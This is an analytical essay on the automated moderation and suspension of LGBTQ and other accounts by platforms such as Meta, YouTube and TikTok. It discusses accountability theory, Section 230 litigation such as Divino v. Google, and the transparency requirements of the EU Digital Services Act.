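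The comparison does not rule out political motives. Legum asked Meta whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings, and the company did not answer that question. He also lists mistakes that affected other critics of Trump, including Albanian groups protesting a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law. His list has the same weakness as Repro Uncensored's, because it leaves out any similar mistakes that affected Trump's supporters.

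### Testing the explanations

Biased classifiers plausibly contribute to unequal enforcement. Laboratory tests have found that words for LGBTQ people raise the scores hate-speech classifiers assign, and that image classifiers label women's clothing as sexual. The Austin bars come closest to a real-world test, because the same accounts posted both near-naked dancers and clothed drag queens, and Meta reportedly flagged the drag queens more. If Neal's description is accurate, bare skin cannot explain the pattern. But the description is one owner's impression, without a count of how many posts of each kind the bars published.

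The accusation of "human exploitation" also suggests an automated cause. It appeared in Berlin and again in Australia, where other venues received notices about drugs or guns, according to Star Observer's *More Australian LGBTQIA+ Social Media Accounts Shut Down By Meta*. San Francisco's Stud was accused of trafficking, a closely related charge. A system trained to find trafficking might react to advertisements that combine dancers, late nights and entry prices. If so, it would affect straight strip clubs too, and a comparison with them would help test this explanation.

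Penalties that spread between linked accounts explain some of the clustering, but not why the first account in each cluster was removed. Soza Martínez lost two Instagram accounts because of one Facebook account. The dozen staff and promoters in Los Angeles may have lost their accounts the same way, although Meta has not confirmed it. Basjia, an Australian artist whose accounts Meta has removed six times since December 2025, now uses three phones to keep her accounts separate.

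Hostile users can also start the process. The Stud suspected that this had happened to it, and a performer named Violent Violette told Index on Censorship that opponents "systematically" report people in her queer cabaret. Neither could see who had reported them. The Stud's posts were old, which suggests that someone went looking for them, but Meta's software might instead have rescanned them. There is firmer evidence that organised complaints can work in general. Repro Uncensored has documented about 100 cases since August 2026 in which coordinated copyright complaints targeted Albanian activists, journalists and news organisations.

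Some complaints may have a financial motive. Digital Rights Watch's *Amid Repro Uncensored and Dutch Queer Groups’ Landmark Legal Action Against Meta* (2026) reports that scammers offer to recover suspended accounts for up to $3,000 and then demand more money under threat of another removal. This is stronger evidence that scammers profit from suspensions than that they cause them, because the threat could work even if victims only believe the scammers can get accounts suspended.

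Child-safety rules overlap with the classifier explanation. The Austin posts carried labels about minors, and Meta has legal and commercial reasons to keep anything sexual away from teenagers. A system with a low threshold for such content would burden gay nightlife even if it treated all bars alike. But hiding a post from teenagers is much milder than closing an account, and there is no public record of how hiding posts led to closing accounts in Austin.

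A general rise in mistaken bans could explain many of the cases campaigners have counted. In 2025 the BBC reported on ordinary users whom Instagram had wrongly accused of child sexual exploitation, and mistaken bans of people with no connection to LGBTQ causes continued in 2026. Thomas Gericke, a German business consultant, told Stroebele Romero that the AI suspends people for "the wildest reasons". The AI systems Meta announced in March 2026 may have made the problem worse, but they cannot have started it, because the first waves came earlier. If mistakes rose equally for everyone, the rise would not be discriminatory, though Meta would still owe these users an explanation.

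The case that Meta deliberately suspends LGBTQ accounts rests mainly on its other decisions. In January 2025 it began to allow claims that gay and transgender people are mentally ill, citing "political and religious discourse" (PinkNews, *Meta now accused of banning abortion advice accounts after LGBTQ+ 'censorship'*, 2025). Legum describes the company's efforts to win over Trump, including a $25 million legal settlement and a $1 million donation to his inauguration. The speech rule explicitly treats LGBTQ people differently, which proves unequal protection from insults without any statistics. But it is weak evidence about whose accounts Meta suspends. No leaked instruction or former employee has linked the suspensions to an order against gay venues, and Meta would have had little reason to restore so many of the accounts if it wanted them gone.

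Meta may not want to harm LGBTQ people, but it can no longer call each of these suspensions a surprise. It has known about them since at least December 2025, and if the employee's warning to one organisation is genuine, staff expected more. The suspensions most likely result from a mixture of oversensitive rules on exploitation and sexual content, penalties that spread between accounts, and some malicious reporting. Such a system would probably burden queer nightlife more than most businesses, but it is unknown how much more, or whether straight venues with similar posts fare any better.

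### Surveys of users

Surveys include people who had nothing removed, so they can compare groups in a way that lists of complaints cannot. The best-known example is *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* by Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021). They ran two surveys, with 207 and 909 respondents, and asked whether platforms had removed their posts or accounts and what the content had been. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported more removals than other respondents.

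Conservative respondents mostly described losing posts that platforms had treated as offensive, as misinformation (often about COVID-19), or as hate speech. Transgender respondents described losing posts labelled "adult" that seemed to follow the rules, posts about transgender or queer issues, and criticism of dominant groups such as men. Black respondents often lost posts about racism. Haimson and colleagues concluded that removals of conservatives' posts were often consistent with the platforms' rules, whereas removals of transgender and Black users' posts often contradicted the rules or fell into grey areas.

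That conclusion depends on respondents' own accounts, because the researchers could not inspect most of the deleted posts or the platforms' reasons for removing them. People tend to remember their own posts as reasonable. The surveys also predate Meta's looser speech rules and its newer AI systems, so they are now mainly historical evidence. They still show that a high removal rate alone does not prove that platforms treated conservatives or transgender people unfairly, which can't be established without examining what the posts contained.

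Newer surveys have not settled whether enforcement discriminates against LGBTQ people. The British TikTok survey by Ungless and colleagues found no simple pattern across LGBTQ groups. EFF's survey invited people to describe abortion-related removals, so it attracted people with complaints and cannot be used to estimate how often such removals occur.

Platform data allow a stronger design. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, followed 9,000 Twitter users who had shared a pro-Trump or a pro-Biden hashtag during the 2020 election. Twitter later suspended the Trump supporters 4.4 times as often. These users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. A neutral rule against misinformation would therefore also have suspended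 more Trump supporters, although the researchers could not tell why Twitter suspended any particular user. A similar study of LGBTQ accounts would start with a fixed sample of users, record what they posted and then track which accounts were suspended.

### Complaints by religious and gender-critical speakers

Some of the clearest examples of platforms restricting speech about gender involve gender-critical speakers, who hold that sex is fixed and should outweigh gender identity in law and language, and religious conservatives, many of whom agree. In 2018 Twitter banned deliberate misgendering of transgender people. That November it permanently suspended Meghan Murphy, a Canadian feminist writer, after she referred to a transgender woman as "him". In 2022 it locked the account of the Babylon Bee, a Christian satire site, for naming Rachel Levine, a transgender US government official, its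 "man of the year". Both accounts returned after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and the company dropped the rule in 2023.

Gender-critical speakers did not need statistics to show that the misgendering rule affected them, because it prohibited a way of speaking that follows directly from their beliefs. Anyone who thinks a nudity rule has a disparate impact on queer venues should accept that a misgendering rule has one on these speakers. The remaining question is whether the burden is justified. Defenders of the rule can say that it protected individuals from targeted abuse and left people free to argue about policy. Critics can answer that someone who believes a transgender woman is a man cannot discuss her case honestly in the required words. The defence is stronger for repeated insults aimed at a private person than for a dispute about a public official.

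In April 2025, the Oversight Board ruled on the bathroom and race posts, two videos whose captions misgendered the person shown. The majority accepted that many people would find the posts offensive, but held that they addressed matters of public concern and were unlikely to incite imminent violence or discrimination. The minority thought the captions attacked transgender people's identity. The Board also recommended letting targets of bullying choose other accounts to report it for them, since some of Meta's rules apply only if the target complains.

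Meta had left both videos up throughout, so the decision does not support the claim that the company was then suppressing gender-critical views, though two hand-picked posts cannot rule it out either. Gender-critical users would need the same kind of evidence as gay bars, which is the share of them that Meta restricts compared with the share of people it restricts who post equally harsh things about other subjects. The same method could test the opposite complaint, that Meta leaves up abuse of transgender people when it would remove similar abuse of another group.

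## What accountability is and how it can be assigned

Meta restored the pages of two Los Angeles gay clubs in September 2026 without explaining why it had suspended them, so nobody had to account for the months the clubs spent without their pages.

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and the person or body it answers to, which he calls a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, regulator, parliament or the press, and the consequences can be as informal as bad publicity.

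A relationship that lacks any of these elements is not accountability. A company that publishes figures is transparent, but it is not accountable if no particular body can question it about them. A government that tells a platform what to remove has control over it, but may not ask it to justify anything. The Oversight Board is a forum with limited power, since Meta can reject its recommendations.

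Accountability also differs from causing a harm, deserving blame and owing compensation. A user who reports a photograph in good faith may help cause its removal without owing anyone an explanation. Blame depends on what people intended or knew, so an engineer who hid bad test results deserves blame even if no forum ever questions her. A careful company may have to explain a mistake for which it turns out to be blameless. A company can also owe very little compensation and still have to give a substantial explanation. X owed Danny Mekić $1.87 for restricting his account, and an order that X appealed required it to explain the automated decision.

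Platforms usually answer to several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A child-safety regulator might criticise Instagram for leaving a picture up, while an equality body might criticise it for removing the same picture.

### The problem of many hands

It can also be hard to tell which actor should answer for a decision. Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. He argued that so many people contribute to a government decision that it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

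The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. She described three further obstacles: people treat software errors as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

The transgender and non-binary couple who raised money for top surgery faced the problem of many hands when Meta removed their posts. Policy staff wrote the instructions but never saw the couple's photographs. Engineers trained the nudity classifier but did not delete anything. The reviewers who removed the posts could say that they had followed the instructions. Each of these excuses may be true, but together they leave the couple with nobody to question.

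Bovens sets out four ways for a forum to deal with this:

- **Corporate:** it holds the organisation itself to account.
- **Hierarchical:** it calls the person at the top, who then questions the staff below.
- **Collective:** it holds any member responsible for everything the organisation did.
- **Individual:** it judges each person by what he or she contributed.

The corporate approach suits content moderation best, because a user does not have to find out which of thousands of employees made the mistake. Judging individuals is fairer for assigning blame, but it requires internal records that outsiders seldom have. It could also fall hardest on low-ranking reviewers, whose names appear beside the final decision. Collective punishment would be unfair to a reviewer who had voted to keep the posts up.

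When several companies are involved, accountability is hard to assign even if each company is treated as one actor. When Valve removed adult games from Steam in 2025, for example, Valve and Mastercard disagreed about who had demanded the removal. A developer who lost sales could identify every company involved and still not know which one to hold accountable.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines create a deeper problem than many hands. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues as follows:

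1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine has this control and passes it to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
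4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer can say that the lift had adapted to the building and that nobody could have foreseen this delay. He thinks society will not give up such machines, so it has to deal with the gap in responsibility.

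The argument is partly right about moderation. Engineers cannot list in advance the photographs that a classifier will misjudge, but they can estimate how many there will be. Suppose tests show that a classifier removes 2% of permitted drag photographs at the chosen threshold, and users post 50,000 such photographs a month. The company can then expect about 1,000 wrongful removals a month. It chooses to accept that number if it could raise the threshold, add training examples or send drag photographs to a reviewer, but does not.

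Matthias's own example of cancer screening supports the same conclusion. The designers of a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. He concludes that the programmer is not to blame for a false alarm if everyone knew the system's limits. That seems fair, but someone is still answerable, because someone chose the balance between the two kinds of error and can give a good reason for it. A platform that removes permitted drag photographs to catch more pornography has made the same kind of choice and may find it harder to defend.

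A small gap in accountability remains because a classifier might misclassify a joke too new for any test to have revealed the problem. It would be unfair to blame the company for the first such removal, but not for the thousandth if users had been appealing for weeks. Engineers may also be unable to explain why a neural network gave a photograph a particular score.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four problems. There may be nobody to blame, the people using a system may be unable to explain its decisions, public bodies may be unable to justify theirs to citizens, and designers may not feel obliged to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps long before machine learning, and they doubt that better technical explanations would be enough. For example, a tool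 that explains every score would do little for a bar whose account was suspended if Meta did not have to show the bar the explanation.

The company is therefore responsible for most wrongful removals, even when software carries them out, because it chose the rules, data and thresholds. Whether anyone can hold it to account depends largely on the law.

### Divino v. Google

In August 2019 a group of LGBTQ video makers sued YouTube and its owner, Google, in California. They alleged that YouTube had discriminated against them by hiding their videos in Restricted Mode, its optional filter for younger viewers, and by cutting off advertising income. They faced three legal gaps.

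The first was constitutional, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2022) explains that it dismissed the free speech claim in 2021 because YouTube is neither a state actor nor a public forum. The court also rejected the video makers' argument that Congress had endorsed the discrimination by protecting platforms from lawsuits.

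That protection comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Congress passed it in 1996, after a New York court had treated an online service as the publisher of its users' posts partly because it moderated them. Under Section 230, courts may not treat a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Courts regard deciding what to exclude as part of publishing, so they usually dismiss lawsuits over removed posts as well as those over posts left up. Judge Virginia DeMarchi (2023) relied on this reading in *Divino Group LLC et al v. Google LLC et al* when she refused to reconsider her decision. Another part of Section 230 protects filtering tools such as Restricted Mode.

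Section 230's effect is clearest in the claim under California's Unruh Act, which forbids businesses to discriminate on grounds including sexual orientation. The video makers said that YouTube restricted their videos but not similar ones by other people, and that it had restricted some on subjects as harmless as drinking tea. According to DeLaney, in *The Alphabet Mafia, Social Media Companies, and Public Accommodations Laws*, they also described call-centre staff connecting the label "shocking content" with "the gay thing". Goldman (2022), in *Court Again Rejects Lawsuit Over YouTube’s Allegedly Discriminatory Content Moderation*, reports that Judge DeMarchi called the allegations of intentional discrimination "very thin" but plausible enough to proceed. She still dismissed the claim because Section 230 barred it. YouTube's use of algorithms did not change this, because the video makers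 had not alleged facts showing that the software itself contributed to the content.

Only a contract claim was left. The video makers accepted that YouTube had broad discretion to remove, restrict or demonetise videos, and DeMarchi dismissed the case for good in July 2023. YouTube's guidelines promised to apply the rules equally to all creators, whatever their background. *Court Finally Rejects “Discrimination” Lawsuit Against YouTube* (Goldman, 2023) notes that YouTube apparently added this sentence in 2021, too late for a lawsuit filed in 2019, and suggests that the company's lawyers should have deleted it. If that is good legal advice, contract law gives platforms a reason to promise users as little as possible.

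Users who are not LGBTQ face this obstacle too. YouTube removed Joseph Mercola's channel under its medical misinformation policy. In *Mercola.Com, LLC v. Google, LLC et al* (2023), a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that his agreement with YouTube allowed the removal and ruled out damages. The Dutch judge in Mekić's case, by contrast, held that a similarly broad term was unfair.

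The *Divino* case lasted almost four years and ended without a finding on whether YouTube had discriminated. In Bovens's terms, the video makers reached a forum, but the forum never made YouTube justify its treatment of their videos.

Goldman thinks courts should reject such claims early. A platform that makes millions of decisions will always make some inconsistent ones, so if a few selected examples were enough, almost any plaintiff could continue. This is a fair objection to using anecdotes as proof, including lists of suspended gay bars. But YouTube held the data that could have shown whether the examples were typical, and the court dismissed the case without examining it.

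Section 230 has limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that it does not block claims that an app misled users about its practices, as EPIC (2024) reports. In August 2026 the same court refused to let Meta and TikTok immediately appeal Section 230 rulings in lawsuits over social media addiction, according to Daily Journal's *9th Circuit rejects Meta, TikTok bid for immediate appeal* (2026). Neither decision concerned removed posts, but the 2024 ruling could help a user who shows that a platform broke a specific promise of equal treatment.

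Repealing Section 230 would not close the gap completely, because *Moody* suggests that the First Amendment protects many of the choices platforms make about public feeds. Repeal could also hurt the people it was supposed to help, because Section 230 lets a platform host a sex educator's posts without fearing a lawsuit over each one.

### Human rights duties

Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty adopted in 1966, a state may restrict expression only by law, for a legitimate aim, and as far as is necessary and proportionate. The state must also protect people's rights against violations by others, including companies.

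Companies are not parties to the treaty. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under these principles, which are not legally binding, companies should look for harm that their business does to people's rights, prevent it and help repair it.

On 24 October 2025, four free-expression monitors applied these ideas to AI in their *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*. They work for the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. They accept that AI can help platforms find hate speech and harassment, but warn that automated moderation can lead to "over-removal, discrimination and censorship".

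The declaration calls on states to make companies assess how their AI affects free expression, under independent scrutiny, and correct any harm they find. States should also appoint independent bodies with expertise in equality to monitor discriminatory effects. Companies should explain how they use AI in moderation and offer appeals with a fixed time limit. A person should be able to oversee the appeal when the context is difficult or the penalty severe, and both conditions would apply to a gay bar that lost its account over a reclaimed slur. The declaration also preserves the user's right to go to court, but this is of little help where national law gives the court no basis for hearing the claim.

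The four monitors returned to the subject in May 2026 in a declaration about children, the OSCE's *Joint Declaration on the Right to Freedom of Expression* (2026). It bears on LGBTQ speech because governments often restrict such speech in the name of child protection. The monitors say that children have their own right to information and that nobody should exclude them from the digital environment because of their sexual orientation. They tell companies to moderate effectively, avoid relying too heavily on automation and carry out regular audits.

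The declarations provide standards a forum could use to judge a company, but neither creates a forum that can impose consequences. They leave that to states, some of which order the removals themselves. Other states may face pressure not to regulate. In June 2026 Irene Khan, the UN's expert on free expression, criticised the United States for using tariffs and sanctions to discourage other countries from regulating American platforms, according to Dawn's *Freedom of expression ‘shrinking dangerously’*.

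### A test for assigning accountability

General duties do not settle who should answer for a particular removal. Four questions can help:

- Who could have changed the outcome by choosing differently?
- Who knew, or should have known, that such removals would happen?
- Who gained?
- Who can repair the harm?

Anyone whose choice could have changed the outcome should have to explain that choice. How much blame is fair depends partly on what they knew, and a company's own statements can be evidence of that. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *LGBTQ Content Creators’ False Advertising Claims Against YouTube Fail* quotes YouTube acknowledging a risk that "important content could be lost" when it applied its Restricted Mode rules without context. This warning suggests that YouTube should have checked how often this happened, though it is too general to prove that the company knew.

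Benefiting from a removal is a reason to make an actor pay compensation, but only if the actor also had some control over the removal. A bar that gains customers when Instagram suspends a rival's account owes the rival nothing, because it had no control over the suspension. Whoever can repair the harm should do so quickly, without waiting for blame to be settled.

The table applies the test to three hypothetical cases involving a photograph of a fully clothed drag performer. In the first, a regulator orders the platform to block the photograph under a ban on LGBT "propaganda". In the second, a new law makes platforms liable for sexual material that reaches children, and the platform responds by banning all drag, although the law does not require it to. In the third, the platform's rules allow drag, but its classifier misclassifies the costume as nudity.

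| Question | State order | Rule adopted from fear of liability | Classifier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have changed the outcome? | The regulator and legislature; the platform only by risking penalties | The platform, with a narrower rule; the legislature, with a clearer law | The platform, through its data, threshold or use of reviewers |
| Who knew or should have known? | The regulator, which chose the photograph | The platform, which knew the rule covered lawful pictures; the legislature, if people had warned it | The platform, if tests or appeals had revealed the problem |
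| Who gained? | The government, politically; the platform, by keeping its market | The platform, by reducing its legal risk; politicians, by appearing to protect children | The platform, by saving on human review |
| Who can repair it? | The regulator or a court, by lifting the order | The platform, by restoring the photograph and changing the rule; the legislature, by amending the law | The platform, by restoring the photograph and correcting the system |
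| Who should answer? | Mainly the state | The platform for its rule, the legislature for the law | The platform |

The platform is still accountable for how it responds to the state order. It can limit the block to the country concerned, tell the performer about the order if the law allows, and challenge the order in court if there is a realistic chance of success. If it removes the photograph worldwide to save trouble, it is responsible for the removal in every other country.

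Accountability is hardest to assign when a platform adopts a rule out of fear of a law, because the platform and the legislature can each describe the other's choice as the real cause. Comparing what the law required with what the platform did helps to assign it. Suppose the law covers 100 of the platform's pictures and the platform removes 1,000. The platform should explain why it removed the other 900. The legislature should explain why the law covered the 100 and why it gave the platform reason to remove so many more, especially if experts had predicted this.

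Accountability is easiest to assign for the classifier error, even though that decision involved the least human judgment. The platform is accountable even if it bought the classifier from another company, because it chose the product and could have tested it on drag photographs first. The supplier may have to answer to the platform, but the performer should not have to pursue a company she has never dealt with.

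The test works only if the facts are available. Nobody outside Tencent and the Chinese government can apply it properly to WeChat's closure of LGBT student accounts, because the public does not know whether officials asked for it.

### Shifting blame and removing too much

Several parties can each be fully accountable for the same outcome, just as two people who push a car off a cliff can both be fully answerable for it. If a forum instead treats accountability as a fixed amount to divide, there is a real danger that each party will blame someone else, as Valve and Mastercard did. Valve could explain why it removed so many games and Mastercard could explain its rule about damage to its brand, and neither explanation would excuse the other company.

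The user also needs one place to go for a remedy. The platform is usually the best choice because it holds the records and can restore the post. Many legal systems similarly let an injured person claim full compensation from any one of several wrongdoers, who then divide the cost among themselves. The exception is when a state ordered the removal, because the platform may not be free to restore the post.

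A more serious objection is that heavy liability makes platforms remove more posts. Sulmicelli (2023), in *Algorithmic content moderation and the LGBTQ+ community’s freedom of expression*, warns that fear of sanctions can produce a "better safe than sorry" effect on queer speech. In the earlier model of a platform's choice, this happens when the law punishes the platform for leaving unlawful posts up but not for removing lawful ones.

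Penalties for wrongful removal would instead encourage platforms to leave posts up, but if they are too high, a platform may leave up abuse that drives LGBTQ people away. Heavy penalties for both wrongful removal and failure to remove unlawful posts would encourage more careful review. Suppose a post has an even chance of being unlawful and reviewing it costs $2. If either mistake costs the platform $1, guessing costs 50 cents on average, so the review is not worthwhile. If either mistake costs $10, guessing costs $5 on average, so the review saves money. But the platform could avoid both penalties by refusing to host the subject, as Craigslist did when it closed its personal ads after FOSTA.

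DeLaney proposes changing Section 230 so that a company would have to prove in court that a challenged restriction was reasonable. This would give the company, which has the data, a reason to produce it, and might have let the *Divino* plaintiffs' discrimination claim go further. But the change could lead to too many lawsuits. Facebook removed 2.9 million posts in the EU for nudity in half a year. If one removal in 1,000 led to a lawsuit, courts would have 2,900 cases from one rule on one platform. Smaller companies might stop allowing posts about sexual subjects to avoid the legal fees.

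The consequence should therefore match the failure. For a single honest mistake, a prompt explanation and restoration may be enough, and they are too small a burden to push a platform into removing more. Fines and damages are easier to justify when a company refuses to explain itself, breaks a specific promise or keeps using a system after learning that it repeatedly makes errors about the same group.

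## Transparency reports and statements of reasons

A court or regulator needs some record of a removal to question the platform about it. A platform can disclose its rules, its reasons for an individual decision, or figures on how well the whole system performs.

| What the platform discloses | What an outsider can ask with it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Its rules | Does the platform forbid this kind of post, and can it justify that? | Whether staff and software follow the rules |
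| Its reasons for one decision | Why did this post disappear, and does the user have grounds to appeal? | Whether the same thing happens to other people |
| The system's performance | How often does the platform make mistakes, and who suffers from them? | Whether any particular removal was right |

The couple who lost their posts about top surgery needed to see the instructions Meta's reviewers were using, which were broader than its public rule on solicitation. They also needed a precise notice to learn which part of their posts had led to the removals, and figures on similar posts to learn whether other transgender users were losing theirs.

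### The Santa Clara Principles and EFF's recommendations

Campaigners set out what platforms should disclose before EU law required disclosure. In 2018 a group of human rights organisations, advocates and academics drew up the Santa Clara Principles. The first edition asked companies to publish numbers on their moderation, notify users and offer appeals. Twelve large companies have endorsed the principles, including Apple, Facebook and Google. Fourteen organisations wrote a longer second edition, published in 2021. It is voluntary, and they did not intend it as a template for legislation.

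The second edition covers reduced reach as well as removal. A notice should identify the post, the exact clause it broke, how the platform found it and whether a government was involved. Published figures should include successful appeals, posts the company restored without an appeal, and the accuracy of automated systems by language and type of content. Companies should also consider reporting how many user complaints came from bots, which would help test the suspicion that hostile campaigns cause some suspensions of queer accounts.

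EFF, which helped write both editions, added eight recommendations on automated moderation in July 2026. Six are mainly for companies:

1. Use automation to help human moderators, not to replace them.
2. Be open about when and how automation affects decisions.
3. Audit automated systems regularly for bias, especially against marginalised communities and in less common languages.
4. Let users appeal and explain the context, and have people decide the appeals promptly.
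5. Assess the effects of moderation on human rights and publish the results.
6. Audit outside vendors by the same standards.

The other two ask lawmakers not to require automated moderation, and not to dictate technical choices in order to favour or disfavour particular speech.

The third recommendation matters most for LGBTQ users, but it doesn't require a company to publish its audit findings. EFF's own example shows why publication matters. Documents leaked by former Meta employee Frances Haugen revealed that Meta's terrorism-detection software had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. An average across all languages could have hidden that failure.

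### What the DSA requires

The EU's Digital Services Act turned much of this into law. Article 14 requires platforms to explain in their terms, in plain language, what they restrict and how they use algorithms and human reviewers to do so. The European Commission runs a database of over 790 sets of terms from more than 400 services. It checks the terms several times a day and highlights changes, so a researcher can see when a company rewrites its nudity rule. The database does not include internal instructions to reviewers.

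Very large platforms must publish their moderation reports twice a year and break down the accuracy figures for their automated systems by official EU language. Until recently, every company chose its own format. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template from July 2025, and the first reports to use it appeared in February 2026. A second set from the very large platforms followed in August.

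When a platform restricts a post or account, Article 17 requires it to send the user a statement of reasons that covers the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and the ways to challenge it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls this the most developed existing example of a record whose contents the law prescribes for every decision. The explanation must be as specific as "reasonably possible", but the law sets no benchmark for specificity. In a complaint about TikTok, GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argued that a standard reply with a general reference to the terms of service is not enough. Many of the notices sent to gay bars whose accounts were suspended would not meet GFF's standard.

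Online platforms must send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to a public database. In September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, and 43% of the statements recorded fully automated decisions. These totals provide little information about speech because, according to the blogger Kieran Maynard, most of the entries come from Google Shopping and almost all of those are about product listings.

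### What one entry contains

On 18 May 2026 the virtual-world game Hotel Hideaway removed something a player had written. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) shows the resulting entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content |
| Ground | Incompatible with terms and conditions |
| Explanation | "Use of profane language is not allowed." |
| Facts relied on | The decision followed "own-initiative investigations" |
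| Category | Illegal or harmful speech |
| Considered illegal? | No |
| Type of content | Text |
| Territory | European Economic Area |
| Automated detection | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully automated |

The entry shows that software found and removed the text without human involvement, under the company's own rule, across 30 countries. It does not include the text, and its "facts" field contains no information about the message. The entry would look the same whether the player had abused someone or used a reclaimed slur among friends.

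The database's design causes some of these gaps. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists every field. The language of the post is optional, and there is no field for the speaker's group, the software's score, the threshold or whether the platform later restored the post. The Commission also excludes the moderated content and personal data from the database. Its *General FAQ* suggests that researchers who need the content apply for access under a separate procedure.

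### What studies of the database have found

Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) found that over 99.8% of a sample of 131 million statements of reasons from November 2023 cited a breach of the platform's own terms. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) examined 439 million statements from eight very large platforms and found that automated systems enforced the vast majority of decisions.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) is the most thorough check of the new reports. It compares all 630 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own reports for the same months. The table shows actions the platforms took on their own initiative under their terms, and its two columns should match.

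| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The figures on automation conflict too. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database entries as fully automated, while TikTok marked 91% of its entries that way. X marked almost all of its entries as involving no automation, although it had supposedly acted on the same day that users posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Ranking platforms by their use of automation from the database alone would therefore be misleading.

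Error rates are also hard to compare. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000, which means little because nearly all posts follow the rules. If 100 posts in a million break a rule, software that removes nothing is 99.99% accurate. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is more useful. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall, the share of violations that the software catches, of 52%. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' posts, which would mean that its software missed almost every violation. The two companies probably use "recall" for different measurements.

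Only Facebook and Instagram gave these figures for all 24 official EU languages. X gave them for seven and Pinterest for none, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead. The European Commission was therefore premature in claiming, in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), that outsiders can now easily compare platforms. But the common format made the mismatches much easier to find, and a regulator can ask each company to explain them.

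Automated moderation with high precision can still produce many wrongful removals. TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them automatically, with a precision of 97.6%, according to Social Media Today. If that rate applies to all the automated removals, about 2.5 million were wrong. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them automatically, according to Drecksler (2026). Drecksler also reports that the number of TikTok's human moderators for the EU had fallen from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738.

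A company can also make its error rate look small by counting mistakes as a share of all posts instead of removals. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts people produced in a quarter. If there were 200 billion posts, that could still mean almost 200 million mistakes. The 96% precision in Facebook's EU report means that about one in 25 automated removals was wrong, which is more informative for someone whose post was just removed.

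### Whether a reader could detect over-removal of LGBTQ speech

At present, a reader cannot tell from transparency reports and statements of reasons how often software wrongly removes transgender people's photographs. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 images for nudity in a month. The database would hold the same 1,000 entries whether 300 of them or only three were permitted photographs of transgender people after surgery. The periodic report might show more errors in the first case, but not whose photographs the software had wrongly removed.

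Removals for nudity have been harder to count since July 2025, when the Commission dropped the database's category for "pornography or sexualized content". "Nudity" is now an optional keyword under "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", the most common category in the database. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) compared the categories with 447 policy documents from 31 services. They argue that the design probably encourages vague reporting, since every breach of a platform's rules is also a breach of its terms. Their automated classification of the documents agreed poorly with a human annotator, but the overlap is visible from the list of categories alone.

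The old entries are also disappearing from public view. The Commission keeps daily files available for download for 540 days, so the last files with the old category are due to be removed in late December 2026.

Several additional fields would make unequal treatment easier to find:

- the exact clause of the rule, as a required field;
- the subject of the post, from a short list that includes sex education, medical images and drag;
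- what triggered the decision, such as a classifier, a user report or a penalty on a linked account;
- the software's score and the threshold, at least in broad bands;
- whether the platform later reversed the decision, and why.

The subject of a post is a better field to record than the speaker's identity. A record of users' sexuality could endanger them, and many posts about drag or sexual health come from people who are not LGBTQ. Under the Santa Clara Principles, companies should similarly report hate speech enforcement by targeted group where the group is apparent, but should not collect data on targeted groups for this purpose.

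Even with these fields, the database would describe only posts that platforms restricted. To calculate a false-positive rate, a researcher also needs the permitted posts that stayed up. A platform could publish that rate by having people check random samples of posts on each subject. For example, reviewers might find that the software removed 50 of 1,000 permitted posts about drag and 10 of 1,000 permitted posts about other stage costumes. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. People would have to label the subject of each post, because software that mistakes a drag costume for nudity may also get the subject wrong.

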